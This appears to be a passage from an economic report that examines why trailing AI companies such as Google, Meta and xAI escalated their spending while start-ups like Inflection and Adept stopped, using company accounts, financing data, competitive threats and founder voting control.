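### Ten cases compared

The table describes each company around the time of its main decision. "Founder control" means founders could outvote other shareholders. For the start-ups, the table records only that founders ran the company, because the split of votes isn't public.

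| Company | Size of gap | Funds | Exposed business | Founder control | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nine months from GPT-4 to Gemini | Large profits | Search | Yes | Escalated |
| Meta | Large after Llama 4 | Large profits | Advertising, less directly | Yes | Escalated |
| xAI | Started from nothing in 2023 | Billions from investors, later SpaceX | None at first | Yes | Escalated, later leased out chips |
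| Apple | More than a year | Large profits | Phones, little harm so far | No | Bought from Google, raised research spending |
| Microsoft | Large for its own models | Large profits | Office software and cloud | No | Backed OpenAI, built its own models |
| Amazon | Large for its own models | Large profits | Cloud and Alexa | No | Backed Anthropic, built its own models |
| Inflection | Small on tests | $1.5 billion raised | None beyond Pi | Founder-led | Staff to Microsoft, stopped |
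| Adept | Unclear | At least $350 million raised | None | Founder-led | Staff to Amazon, stopped |
| Character.AI | Unclear | About $190 million raised | Its own app | Founder-led | Founders to Google, stopped |
| 01.AI | Small in users' votes | Several hundred million dollars, reportedly | None | Founder-led | Stopped large pretraining |

The size of the gap explains little about which labs stopped. Inflection and 01.AI stopped when their models were fairly close to the best, while Meta and xAI spent heavily from much further behind. These cases show that differences in money, customers or ambition can easily outweigh the effect of the gap, but they don't refute the discouragement prediction.

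Money alone does not make a trailing company escalate its spending, since Apple had the money and did not. A lack of money better explains why companies stopped, since all four that did were start-ups without profits. But xAI was also a start-up without profits, and it raised $6 billion in May 2024, two months after Inflection's exit. That was about four times what Inflection had raised in its whole existence. A start-up's funds depend partly on whom investors are willing to back, and Musk could raise far more than Adept's founders could.

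The explanation that trailing labs spent more to protect a threatened business fits Google well, but xAI increased its spending without having such a business. Microsoft and Amazon had large businesses that AI could disrupt, and they protected them largely by buying stakes in leading labs. A threat therefore gives a company a reason to obtain good AI, but not necessarily to build it.

Founder control is the only trait in the table that separates the first three companies from the next three. This is suggestive, but six companies is a small sample. If three of the six have some trait and three escalated, the two groups will match exactly by luck one time in 20. The table compares four traits, so the chance that at least one of them matches is closer to one in five. Founders also ran all four companies that stopped, so having a founder in charge is not enough to keep a lab competing.

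The match between founder control and escalation also depends on how we classify the responses. Microsoft set up a new team and increased its spending, so it could count as having escalated, in which case founder control would no longer separate the two groups. Google's merger of its research groups looks less dramatic than Meta's hiring, and we could reasonably class it closer to Microsoft's response.

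The ten cases aren't independent either. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the people who left three of the start-ups, and Google supplied the model that Apple bought. Sometimes one company could stop because another had decided to spend more. The list also omits labs that did nothing dramatic, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, which kept training models mainly for business customers. There may be others like them, since a lab that keeps roughly the same budget after falling behind gets little news coverage.

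## Company accounts: who could afford to keep spending

Listed companies have to publish their spending whether or not it makes news, so their accounts give a more even record than press coverage does. The table shows yearly capex for four of them, in billions of dollars. The brackets show capex as a percentage of revenue, then of operating cash flow, which is the cash a business brings in before it buys buildings and equipment. If the second percentage is above 100%, the company has to cover the difference by using savings, borrowing or selling shares.

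| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 31 (11%, 34%) | 32 (10%, 32%) | 53 (15%, 42%) | 91 (23%, 56%) |
| Meta | 32 (27%, 63%) | 28 (21%, 40%) | 39 (24%, 43%) | 72 (36%, 62%) |
| Microsoft | 25 (12%, 29%) | 35 (15%, 34%) | 56 (21%, 44%) | 83 (27%, 52%) |
| Amazon | 64 (12%, 136%) | 53 (9%, 62%) | 83 (13%, 72%) | 132 (18%, 94%) |

These figures come from the companies' own accounts, including Meta (2026) for Meta's last two years. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its row shows calendar-year totals added up from quarterly figures. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, which it was building in large numbers in 2022. xAI was private throughout these years, so it appears only in the 2026 figures below.

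### Did trailing companies raise spending faster?

OpenAI and Anthropic led for much of this period, but they were private companies that rented most of their compute. The closest published substitute for their spending is the capex of Microsoft and Amazon, which built data centres for them.

| Growth in capex | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2% | 63% | 74% |
| Meta | −12% | 40% | 84% |
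| Microsoft | 42% | 58% | 50% |
| Amazon | −17% | 57% | 59% |

In 2023, when Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, Alphabet's capex barely rose, while Microsoft's rose 42%. If falling behind made a company spend faster, we would expect the opposite. The figures fit better with Google's decision to pool the chips and researchers it already had. In 2024, Alphabet's capex grew only slightly faster than Microsoft's and Amazon's.

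In 2025, Meta's capex grew fastest, and Alphabet, which was behind for part of the year, came second. These figures look more favourable to the idea, but Meta's spending was already growing at that pace before Llama 4 came out. Meta spent $13.7 billion in the first three months of 2025, about twice as much as a year earlier, and its capex was still roughly double the previous year's in the next two quarters. Growth then fell below 50% for two quarters before returning to about 80% in mid-2026.

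In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's capex rose 107% and Meta's rose 71%. Both companies trailed for much of that time. Meta's full-year forecast implied growth close to the industry average.

Meta's research and development costs changed more clearly after Llama 4. They rose 22% year over year in the first half of 2025, 38% in the second half, and 57% in the first half of 2026. Even Apple, which wasn't trying to reach the frontier, raised its research spending by 32%. Meta also reported that share-based pay rose 58% in the second quarter of 2026 with 1% fewer employees, which fits its expensive hiring of AI researchers.

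Research costs are a better sign of Meta's reaction than capex, but they are an imperfect measure of catch-up spending because they include virtual reality research and some of the cost of running servers. Pay for AI researchers was also rising at other companies. The accounts support the view that Meta increased its research effort after its setback, but they don't show that trailing companies generally raised capex faster than the companies supplying the leaders.

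### Why capex is an imperfect measure

Demand from cloud customers could explain much of Alphabet's capital spending, because Alphabet would build data centres to serve them even if it had no chatbot. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

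Meta attributed its forecast growth in 2026 capex to both its superintelligence lab and its "core business", without dividing the total between them. AI research and advertising are also becoming harder to separate, because Meta has begun using its Muse models to analyse posts and advertisements. In tests outside its live services, the models did this better than its older systems at less than a fifth of the processing cost, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

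Higher prices can raise capex without adding compute. In April 2026, Meta raised both ends of its capex forecast by $10 billion. It attributed the increase to more expensive components and the cost of data centre capacity for later years, and Zuckerberg singled out memory chips (Gerut, 2026, *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast*). The part of the increase caused by higher prices shouldn't count as escalation.

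Alphabet's capex leaves out the cloud capacity it was renting from other companies. S&P Global (2026) reported that this capacity was more expensive and that Alphabet rented it because it was short of its own. Capex also leaves out the chips that Google makes for sale. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet didn't explain the increase, but sales of its TPU systems were contributing noticeably to revenue by then.

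The Microsoft figures in the table count only cash paid for property and equipment. Microsoft's own headline figure also includes equipment acquired through finance leases, which brings its 2025 spending to about $118 billion, compared with $83 billion in the table.

### Profits from another business

A company with a profitable older business can fund an AI lab without persuading outsiders that the lab will succeed. Meta's apps made an operating profit of $102.5 billion in 2025, and the company's free cash flow was $43.6 billion.

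In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986), Michael Jensen argued that this freedom leads managers to overspend. Running a larger company brings them more power and often more pay, so they would rather invest spare cash in poor projects than return it to shareholders. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which earned huge sums when prices rose in the 1970s and kept spending heavily on exploration even when returns were too low to justify it. He thought debt could help, because it commits managers to paying out cash.

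Jensen used "free cash flow" to mean the cash left after a company has funded every worthwhile project. The usual accounting measure subtracts everything the company spent, worthwhile or not. A company that wasted $50 billion on data centres could therefore show no free cash flow in its accounts but have $50 billion by Jensen's definition.

Meta's virtual reality division, Reality Labs, may be an example of what Jensen had in mind. It lost $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, and an independent company with its $2.2 billion of revenue could not easily have raised that much every year. But large losses don't prove that managers are wasting money, since a good long-term investment can also lose a lot in its early years. In October 2026, Meta said it would move some of the division's funding to AI, according to Gerut.

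Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) tested whether money from one business affects a company's spending in another. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their unrelated businesses compared with other firms in those industries. Cheaper oil hadn't made those businesses less promising, so the parent companies probably cut investment because they had less cash. By the same logic, strong advertising profits could have let Google and Meta fund AI research that a separate company would have had to cut.

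However, Jensen's argument predicts that a leader with too much cash will overspend too, so it can explain a large AI budget but not why that budget would rise after a setback. It also fits Apple poorly, given the company's large share buybacks.

### Investors and lenders

xAI had no older business to fund it, so it relied on investors who would tolerate losses, and later on SpaceX's shareholders. SpaceX's quarterly filing shows $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September 2026, up from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025, despite its heavy spending. The share sale in June was probably the main reason.

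By 2026, even Alphabet was raising money this way. In June it sold $84.8 billion of shares, including $10 billion to Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). In the third quarter it sold another $12.4 billion of shares and borrowed $28.7 billion, whereas a year earlier it had been buying back its own shares.

Meta relied more on debt. It borrowed $29.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so its long-term debt almost tripled in 18 months, from $28.8 billion to $83.7 billion. It also stopped buying back shares, which had cost it $26.2 billion in 2025.

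A company can also have someone else own the data centre. In October 2025, Meta set up a joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build its Hyperion site in Louisiana, at a cost of about $27 billion. The Blue Owl funds own 80%, and Meta rents the site for an initial four years with options to extend. This keeps most of the cost out of Meta's capex and makes it easier for Meta to leave. But Meta guaranteed the investors a minimum value for the site if it leaves, so it still carries some risk.

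### When a rich company can outlast a poor one

A rich company may also have a reason to keep competing if a poorer rival might run out of money first. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why investors might abandon a good company after one bad result. In the model, investors can't verify a company's earnings, so the company could keep its profits and claim it had none. Investors therefore make further funding depend on how much the company pays them.

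Suppose a start-up needs $10 billion for each of two AI models, built one after the other. Each model has a 60% chance of bringing in $40 billion and a 40% chance of bringing in $4 billion. Investors can count on getting back only $4 billion from a single model, so they wouldn't fund just one. But they can offer to fund the second only if the start-up pays them $25.6 billion from the first. A start-up whose first model succeeded would accept, because it could expect to keep $21.6 billion from the second, which equals the amount it pays above $4 billion. Over the two models, the investors can expect a profit of about $3.4 billion.

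Suppose a rich rival cuts its prices, which lowers the first model's chance of success from 60% to 30%. The investors would expect to lose about $1.3 billion. If they expected the price cuts, they wouldn't fund the start-up. If they had already agreed to the deal, the start-up would be more likely to miss the payment and lose its second round of funding. The rival gains by driving it out if the price cuts cost less than the extra profit from having one fewer competitor.

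Investors can make price cuts against the start-up pointless by promising to fund it even after a bad result, but the start-up then has less reason to pay them back. The model therefore predicts that poor companies will be vulnerable wherever outsiders find it hard to judge their results.

AI differs from the standard story because the trailing companies were often the rich ones. Google and Meta could afford to wait for OpenAI's or Anthropic's investors to lose patience, and neither had to convince a new investor after each disappointing model. This might have made staying in the race more attractive to them. But there's little sign that they were trying to make the leaders run out of money. Google even helped Anthropic compete by renting and selling it chips.

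Chips also make AI labs easier to fund than the companies in the model. At the depreciation rate Zhang and colleagues used for Meta's servers, $10 billion of servers would still be worth $7.4 billion after a year. If the start-up in the example had spent all $10 billion on servers, and its investors could seize them after a failure, they would get back at least $11.4 billion. They could then safely fund a single AI model, and a rival's price cuts wouldn't deter them. In practice, labs spend some of the money on salaries and electricity, and the chips would be worth less if the whole industry were in trouble.

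xAI may have kept raising money while Inflection and Adept stopped competing partly because it was buying equipment that other labs wanted. Investors who doubted its model, Grok, could still see value in its supercomputer, Colossus. Musk's reputation surely helped too.

### The limits visible in 2026

By the third quarter of 2026, both Alphabet and Meta were spending more on capex than their businesses brought in.

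| July to September 2026 | Capex | Share of revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 40% | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 54% | −$2.1 billion |
| SpaceX's AI business | $16.4 billion | 218% | Not available |

Meta's free cash flow had been $10.6 billion a year earlier. Over that year, its operating cash flow grew about 9%, but capex grew 80%. The shortfall was small for a company with $90 billion of cash and securities in June, but it was likely to grow. To meet its capex forecast, Meta had to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion in the last quarter. If operating cash flow was $36 billion, as it had been a year earlier, free cash flow would fall to between −$13 billion and −$23 billion. Meta expected much higher revenue than a year earlier, so the shortfall may be smaller.

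Alphabet's negative free cash flow partly reflects timing. Changes in items such as unpaid bills, taxes and inventory used $17.4 billion of cash, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that swing, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. But the pressure on cash may continue, because Alphabet planned to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter, and Gerut reports that its capex is likely to reach $300 billion in 2027.

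SpaceX's AI business depends most on outside money. It spent $16.4 billion on capex and took in $7.6 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $2.4 billion, enough to cover about a seventh of that capex. Analysts expected the whole company's capex to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut. Those forecasts depend on lenders continuing to lend to SpaceX.

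Comparing capex with revenue for a single quarter makes the business look worse than it is, since a data centre earns money for years. SpaceX's AI revenue had grown from $813 million a year earlier, but most of the increase came from Anthropic's lease, so it isn't evidence that Grok will pay for itself.

Investors have reacted badly to some of this spending, but not consistently. KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reports that Meta's shares fell in October 2025 when the company warned of much higher costs for 2026. They fell more than 6% in after-hours trading in April 2026, when Meta raised its capital spending forecast. Alphabet and Amazon also reported heavy spending that day, but their shares rose, partly because their cloud businesses were already making money from AI.

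Six months later the positions had reversed. Meta's shares rose more than 5% after hours on October 21, despite its negative free cash flow, because revenue beat expectations. Alphabet's fell more than 11% a week later, when search revenue grew more slowly than analysts expected. Investors seem to tolerate high capex as long as the main business is growing quickly enough to pay for it.

A fall in the share price leaves a company's cash unchanged, but it matters more if the company is selling new shares. If Alphabet's shares fall 11%, it has to issue about 12% more of them to raise the same amount. Alphabet's spending would also be hard to cut quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031, though they aren't necessarily all for AI.

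### Being able to spend and having a reason to

In the 2005 model of Aghion and colleagues, a laggard wants to spend 0.21 when a firm level with its rival earns a quarter of a leader's profit. If the laggard can raise only 0.10, more money will increase its spending, but only up to 0.21. Even with ten times as much cash, it would spend far less than the 0.75 that a level firm spends. A trailing lab can therefore spend more when it gets more money without contradicting the discouragement prediction.

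A rich company needs a reason besides its wealth to keep racing, such as a business to protect or a founder who wants to lead. The exceptions are managers like those Jensen describes, who spend money because they have it, and companies that hope to outlast a poorer rival.

Looking at companies that lose cash for reasons unrelated to AI can help tell the two apart, as in Lamont's study of oil. Meta took a $10 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 to settle claims about young people's safety, but still raised the bottom of its capex forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion. This was a mild test because the settlement spreads the payments over ten years, but the higher forecast suggests that Meta wasn't yet short of money for AI.

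On October 21, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, and Meta said it would appeal. The outcome may be a harder test of whether cash limits Meta's AI spending. If Meta loses and cuts its AI budget while its models and market stay the same, that would be good evidence that it does. If Meta borrows the money and keeps building, its reasons for staying in the race matter more than its cash.

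## What falling behind threatened in each company's main business

A rich company might keep building AI because its existing business will suffer for as long as it stays behind. If that loss is large enough and catching up would prevent it, the threat can make a trailing company spend more than one that is level with its rivals. If this explains why trailing labs spent more, the companies with the most to lose in their existing businesses should have increased their spending the most.

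### Google's search engine

In 2022, Google's search business brought in $162 billion, or 57% of Alphabet's revenue. Losing even a small part of that would cost Google more than a chatbot could earn at first. Kan and colleagues put Gemini's annualised revenue at $12 billion in mid-2026, slightly less than 5% of what search was earning by then.

Investors reacted to the danger early. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023, the day Reuters pointed out the error in Bard's advertisement. Bove (2023), in *A robot’s $100 billion error*, blamed the mistake, but there was other bad news. TechCentral reported that Google's presentation that day gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of search. It also reported that Microsoft had shown a version of Bing with ChatGPT's functions a day earlier.

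At an interest rate of 5%, a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value implies that investors expected it to earn $5 billion a year less forever. That is about a twelfth of its 2022 profit, so they expected limited damage to search rather than its collapse. The fall reflects only one day's news, and the shares had recovered by mid-May. But it comes close to measuring what investors thought Google would lose by falling behind, because they had known about ChatGPT for ten weeks and learned that day mostly that Google's answer to it was weak.

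Investors apparently expected AI to hurt Google's search business even when Google was near the frontier, which suggests that being behind was only part of the problem. In May 2025, weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in the best-known ranking of models by users, the Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in court that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time. He attributed the fall to people using AI. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% that day, although Google said its total number of searches was still growing.

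In July 2024, a Barclays analyst asked Sundar Pichai whether the industry might overbuild and what the spending would return. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). He added that if Google built too much, it could use the infrastructure elsewhere in the company. The NZ Herald reported that Alphabet's capex that quarter was $13 billion, almost double that of a year earlier.

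Pichai's answer fits a losing penalty, but building too little would also be the greater risk if the prize were enormous or if spare data centres kept most of their value. He was also defending a budget to people who doubted it, and Business Insider noted that he gave no specifics about how Alphabet would make more money from AI. A chief executive who thought overinvesting was the greater risk would presumably have cut the budget already, so we should expect almost any company that is spending heavily to say something similar, whatever its motive.

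Search revenue kept growing. In the table below, the first row's figures come from FXStreet (2024) and AP (2024), the second row's from investingLive's *Alphabet posted better-than-expected Q3 earnings and revenue* (2025), and the third row's from Xinhua.

| Third quarter | Search revenue | Growth in a year | Share of Alphabet's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $49.4 billion | 12% | 56% |
| 2025 | $56.6 billion | 15% | 55% |
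| 2026 | $63.4 billion | 12% | 50% |

Search grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025 (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*) and 17% again in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). It became a smaller part of Alphabet because the cloud business grew much faster.

This could mean that chatbots were never much of a threat to search, or that Google protected search by spending on Gemini and AI-written answers. Nobody knows what search would have earned without that spending.

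The slowdown to 12% might be an early sign of damage. Paid clicks on Google's ads rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 11% over the first nine months, according to Rijo. But Pichai said searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, so people weren't leaving. Some may be getting what they need from an AI answer without clicking on an ad. In that case, Google's own AI is causing part of the damage, and a better model wouldn't prevent it.

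### Meta's fear of other companies' platforms

Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, but a chatbot doesn't replace Instagram as directly as it replaces a search engine. Mark Zuckerberg has worried publicly for years about depending on someone else's platform. Most people use Facebook and Instagram on phones whose software Apple or Google controls. In 2021, Apple began letting iPhone users block apps from tracking them, which made ads harder to target. Meta said this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, Wallace reports, or about 9% of that year's revenue.

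Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that being "constrained by what Apple will let us build" had been a formative experience. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, he said building on closed platforms had made Meta more eager to invest in open AI. If Meta built its assistant on a competitor's model, that competitor could raise the price or restrict what the assistant did.

A loss like the one Apple caused could justify a lot of spending. At an interest rate of 5%, losing $10 billion every year is equivalent to losing $200 billion today, which is the top of the range Zuckerberg gave for the spending he approved at the end of 2025. But that assumes the loss would be certain and permanent, and Meta's revenue grew by more than 70% between 2022 and 2025 despite Apple's change.

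AI models are also easier to replace than phones. Apple could choose among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using it. Zuckerberg counters that the leading labs may keep their best models to themselves. He called this "quite dangerous" in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He was promoting the Muse agent at the time.

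Meta still depends on other companies' platforms, even with its own model. Muse reaches iPhone users through Apple's App Store, and Amazon has already blocked it, according to *Why Muse May Never Need Ads* (MBI Deep Dives, 2026).

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks Zuckerberg's obsession with being a platform has harmed Meta (*An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*). His reason, given in Stratechery's *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg*, a speech he imagined Zuckerberg making, is that a platform exists to feature other companies' products, while an advertising business needs to capture attention for itself. Even if Thompson is right about what is good for Meta, the fear could still explain its spending, since Zuckerberg acts on his own estimate of the danger.

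### Agents that could replace advertising

Advertising could also suffer if people let an AI agent do their shopping. Azhar (2026) argues in *Your agent, whose interests?* that effective agents would end up standing between people and everything they buy. Advertisers pay Meta to influence people's choices, and they would pay less if software made those choices by comparing prices.

Meta's own agent, Muse, could have this effect. MBI Deep Dives notes that a user can tell Muse to always check for a cheaper way to book something. Muse launched without ads, and Meta promised to keep conversations with it away from advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Meta plans to charge sellers a small fee on each purchase instead.

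Suppose a shop spends $10 on Meta's ads for every $100 pair of shoes it sells. If the shop stops advertising and Muse finds its buyers for a 3% fee, Meta earns $3 per pair instead of $10, so it would need more than three times as many sales to earn the same amount. The first orders that agents placed with the delivery company DoorDash were about two thirds smaller than usual, which would reduce any percentage fee.

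Agents are also expensive to run, and Muse gives users up to 100 million tokens a week for free, according to the newsletter Sources. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that Meta would try to make money from Muse "somewhat sooner" than it usually does with new products, partly because of computing costs (Sunny K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*).

Zuckerberg nevertheless expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). EconoTimes reports that Meta's ad revenue rose 26% in the third quarter of 2026, so advertising showed no visible harm by then, but Muse had been available for only about three weeks of that quarter.

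Releasing a product that might reduce its ad sales makes sense for Meta if it expects rivals' agents to take that money anyway. The decision is better evidence of fear than anything Zuckerberg has said, because it puts Meta's income at risk. It isn't conclusive, since he may believe the fees will be worth more than the ads.

### What Zuckerberg said about misspending

In September 2025, Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath that "misspending a couple of hundred billion" dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*; quoted in Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to US data centres and operations through 2028, according to Fortune (2025).

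Whether he was right depends on how likely he thought superintelligence was. If it had a 10% chance of arriving soon, and Meta would waste $200 billion if it didn't, then building too slowly was the greater risk only if it would cost Meta more than $1.8 trillion, which was close to the value of the whole company. At a 50% chance, the threshold would be $200 billion.

The risk he described was building too slowly if superintelligence turned out to be possible. That is mainly a missed opportunity, and he didn't tie it to any damage to Facebook or Instagram. A year later, he said Meta would want to build its own models because superintelligence would help it run the company better and make new products. Executives may prefer to talk about opportunities rather than fears, so a defensive motive is still possible. But his public statements, apart from those about platforms, give it little support.

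He was also vague about returns. When an analyst asked him in April 2026 what signs would show that the investment was on track, he called it "a very technical question" and said he didn't think Meta had a very precise plan for how each product would grow, Gerut reports. His comparison of the two risks therefore probably rests more on judgement than on a forecast.

### xAI had little to defend

The risk of harm to an older business can't explain why xAI began spending, because it had none when Elon Musk founded it. It bought X, which sells advertising, only in 2025, after it had built Colossus. Chatbots don't threaten SpaceX's rocket or satellite internet businesses.

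Lerner's explanation for disk drives might apply to xAI, since Grok's income wouldn't replace any older sales. But Inflection and Adept had no older business either, and they stopped trying to catch up.

xAI's money and building speed made a catch-up attempt possible, but Musk still needed a reason to try. A very large prize would be enough, since even a 5% chance of owning a business worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion. In that case xAI's spending wouldn't contradict the discouragement prediction, because it might have spent even more if it had been level with OpenAI. Musk may also have had personal reasons for wanting to lead.

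### Did the most exposed companies spend the most?

The table uses each company's 2025 accounts to show how much of its revenue came from the business that AI seemed most likely to affect.

| Company | Business that AI might affect | Share of revenue | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | 98% | 36% |
| Alphabet | Search | 56% | 23% |
| Apple | iPhone | 50% | 3% |
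| Microsoft | Office and other business software | 43% | 27% |
| xAI | None at first | 0% | Not public |

Meta had the most revenue at stake and spent the largest share of it on capex, as the explanation predicts. The other companies don't follow the pattern. Microsoft outspent Alphabet relative to its size, Apple spent very little, and xAI spent heavily with nothing to protect. Alphabet and Microsoft also build data centres for cloud customers, which makes their figures hard to compare with Meta's.

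Apple fits this explanation better if we also consider how falling behind would do damage. Its weak models hadn't hurt iPhone sales. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine on its devices, and AI could threaten those payments if it led people to search less. A better Apple model wouldn't prevent that. Apple therefore had little to gain from an expensive catch-up attempt.

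That is weak evidence for the losing penalty, because Apple also had no founder in control and no tradition of building huge data centres, which could also explain its restraint. It's also easy to decide that a business wasn't exposed after seeing that its owner didn't spend, so a fair test would need estimates of each company's exposure made before the spending began.

### Spending after the threat recedes

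How a company behaves after catching up should be more revealing than what its executives say. In the 2005 model, when the penalty for losing is twice the leader's profit, a laggard spends 1.15 and a firm level with its rival spends 0.75. A company facing a penalty that large would therefore cut its spending by about 35% after catching up.

Google came close to providing this test. It returned to the frontier in November 2025 with Gemini 3, and its search revenue was growing quickly. But its capex more than doubled, from $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion (121% of its operating cash flow) a year later, according to Rijo. That rise was at least as fast as the industry's, so Google didn't cut back even relative to other companies. In 2023, when the threat to search looked most urgent, its capex had risen only 2%.

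The timing is evidence against the idea that fear for search drove Alphabet's total capex, but it is weaker evidence about spending on Gemini. Google had already committed to many of its data centres, and cloud customers wanted more capacity. Its models also fell behind again within months, so its managers may never have felt safe. The compute Google gave the Gemini team before and after November 2025 would be a better measure, but Google doesn't publish it.

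Forecasts that managers wrote before they had to defend the spending would also be better evidence than remarks on an earnings call. If Google's planners estimated in late 2022 how much search revenue the company would lose with and without a competitive chatbot, the difference between the two figures would be the penalty they expected for falling behind. Court cases sometimes make such documents public.

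Meta may soon face a clearer choice between promoting Muse and protecting its advertising revenue. If Meta keeps promoting Muse after it starts to reduce that revenue, Zuckerberg probably believes that rivals' agents would take the money anyway. If Meta holds Muse back to protect its ads, as Google reportedly did with its chatbot before ChatGPT, then fear of those rivals probably wasn't the main reason for the spending.

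## Founder control and executive ambition

Musk and Zuckerberg both wanted their companies to lead in AI, and each had enough votes to pursue that whether or not other shareholders agreed. Fear for an older business can't explain why Musk entered the AI race, and it may explain only part of Zuckerberg's spending.

### How a minority owner gets most of the votes

Most companies give every share one vote. A dual-class company also has shares with extra votes, usually ten each, which its founders and other insiders keep. If a founder owns 15 million shares with ten votes each and outside investors own 85 million with one vote each, the founder has 150 million of the 235 million votes, or 64%, while owning 15% of the company. When all of the founder's shares carry ten votes and all other shares carry one, the founder needs just over one eleventh of the shares for a majority.

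Founders' shares normally lose their extra votes when the founder sells them, so a founder who wants to stay in control has a reason not to sell. The founder also loses voting power when the company issues new one-vote shares, but not when it issues shares without votes.

| Event | Founder's share of the company | Founder's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 15% | 64% |
| Founder sells 5 million shares | 10% | 53% |
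| Company sells 30 million one-vote shares | 12% | 57% |
| Company sells 30 million non-voting shares | 12% | 64% |

Buybacks have the opposite effect because they reduce the number of votes outsiders hold. They helped raise Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in October 2026, when he owned about 13.4% of the company, according to Gerut's *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (2026).

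Musk has even more control over SpaceX, which owns xAI. Before SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, he held 93.6% of its ten-vote shares and 85.1% of all votes, investingLive (2026) reports. Based on the share counts in SpaceX's quarterly filing, the ten-vote shares carried 87% of the votes in mid-October. If Musk still owned 93.6% of them, those shares alone gave him 81% of all votes. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, so he would have to vote for his own dismissal. A group of pension funds complained about this in a letter, Fortune (2026) reports.

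Google's case is less clear. Page and Brin together held slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes at the end of 2024, but neither had a majority alone, and neither runs the company. Pichai, a hired manager, defended the company's AI budget to investors, though outside shareholders couldn't have removed him while both founders supported him.

### Committing $100 billion before seeing the models

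At the end of 2025, Zuckerberg committed Meta to what he estimated was $100 billion to $200 billion of spending before he had seen his new lab's models. He recalled on the Cheeky Pint podcast that he had asked Wang whether Wang was sure it would work.

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, was worried too. Witman reports that, according to Wang, she took him aside many times at a year-end gathering of executives in Hawaii to tell him that the model had to be good. She said Meta would be fine if it was, but failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Wang didn't say that she had tried to stop the spending.

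Meta also decided in late 2025 that it would need outside funding. According to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026), its managers showed the board forecasts in May 2026 that the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn.

Meta's directors presumably approved the budget, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect all of them. Shareholders who disagreed with him could propose resolutions, as they had before. A proposal to give every Meta share one vote failed in 2024, although its supporters claim that 84% of outside shareholders backed it, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page run by the investor network PRI.

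Shareholders could also sell their stock. This was a stronger threat now that Meta expected to need outside money, because Zuckerberg's voting control doesn't let him force investors to buy.

### Meta's plan for shares without votes

In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of nonvoting shares, Class C. Every shareholder will receive one for each share they own, and the change takes effect on January 19, 2027. Entities holding Zuckerberg's shares approved the plan with 56.1% of the votes, and Meta didn't ask other shareholders to vote (Meta, *Schedule 14C*, 2026).

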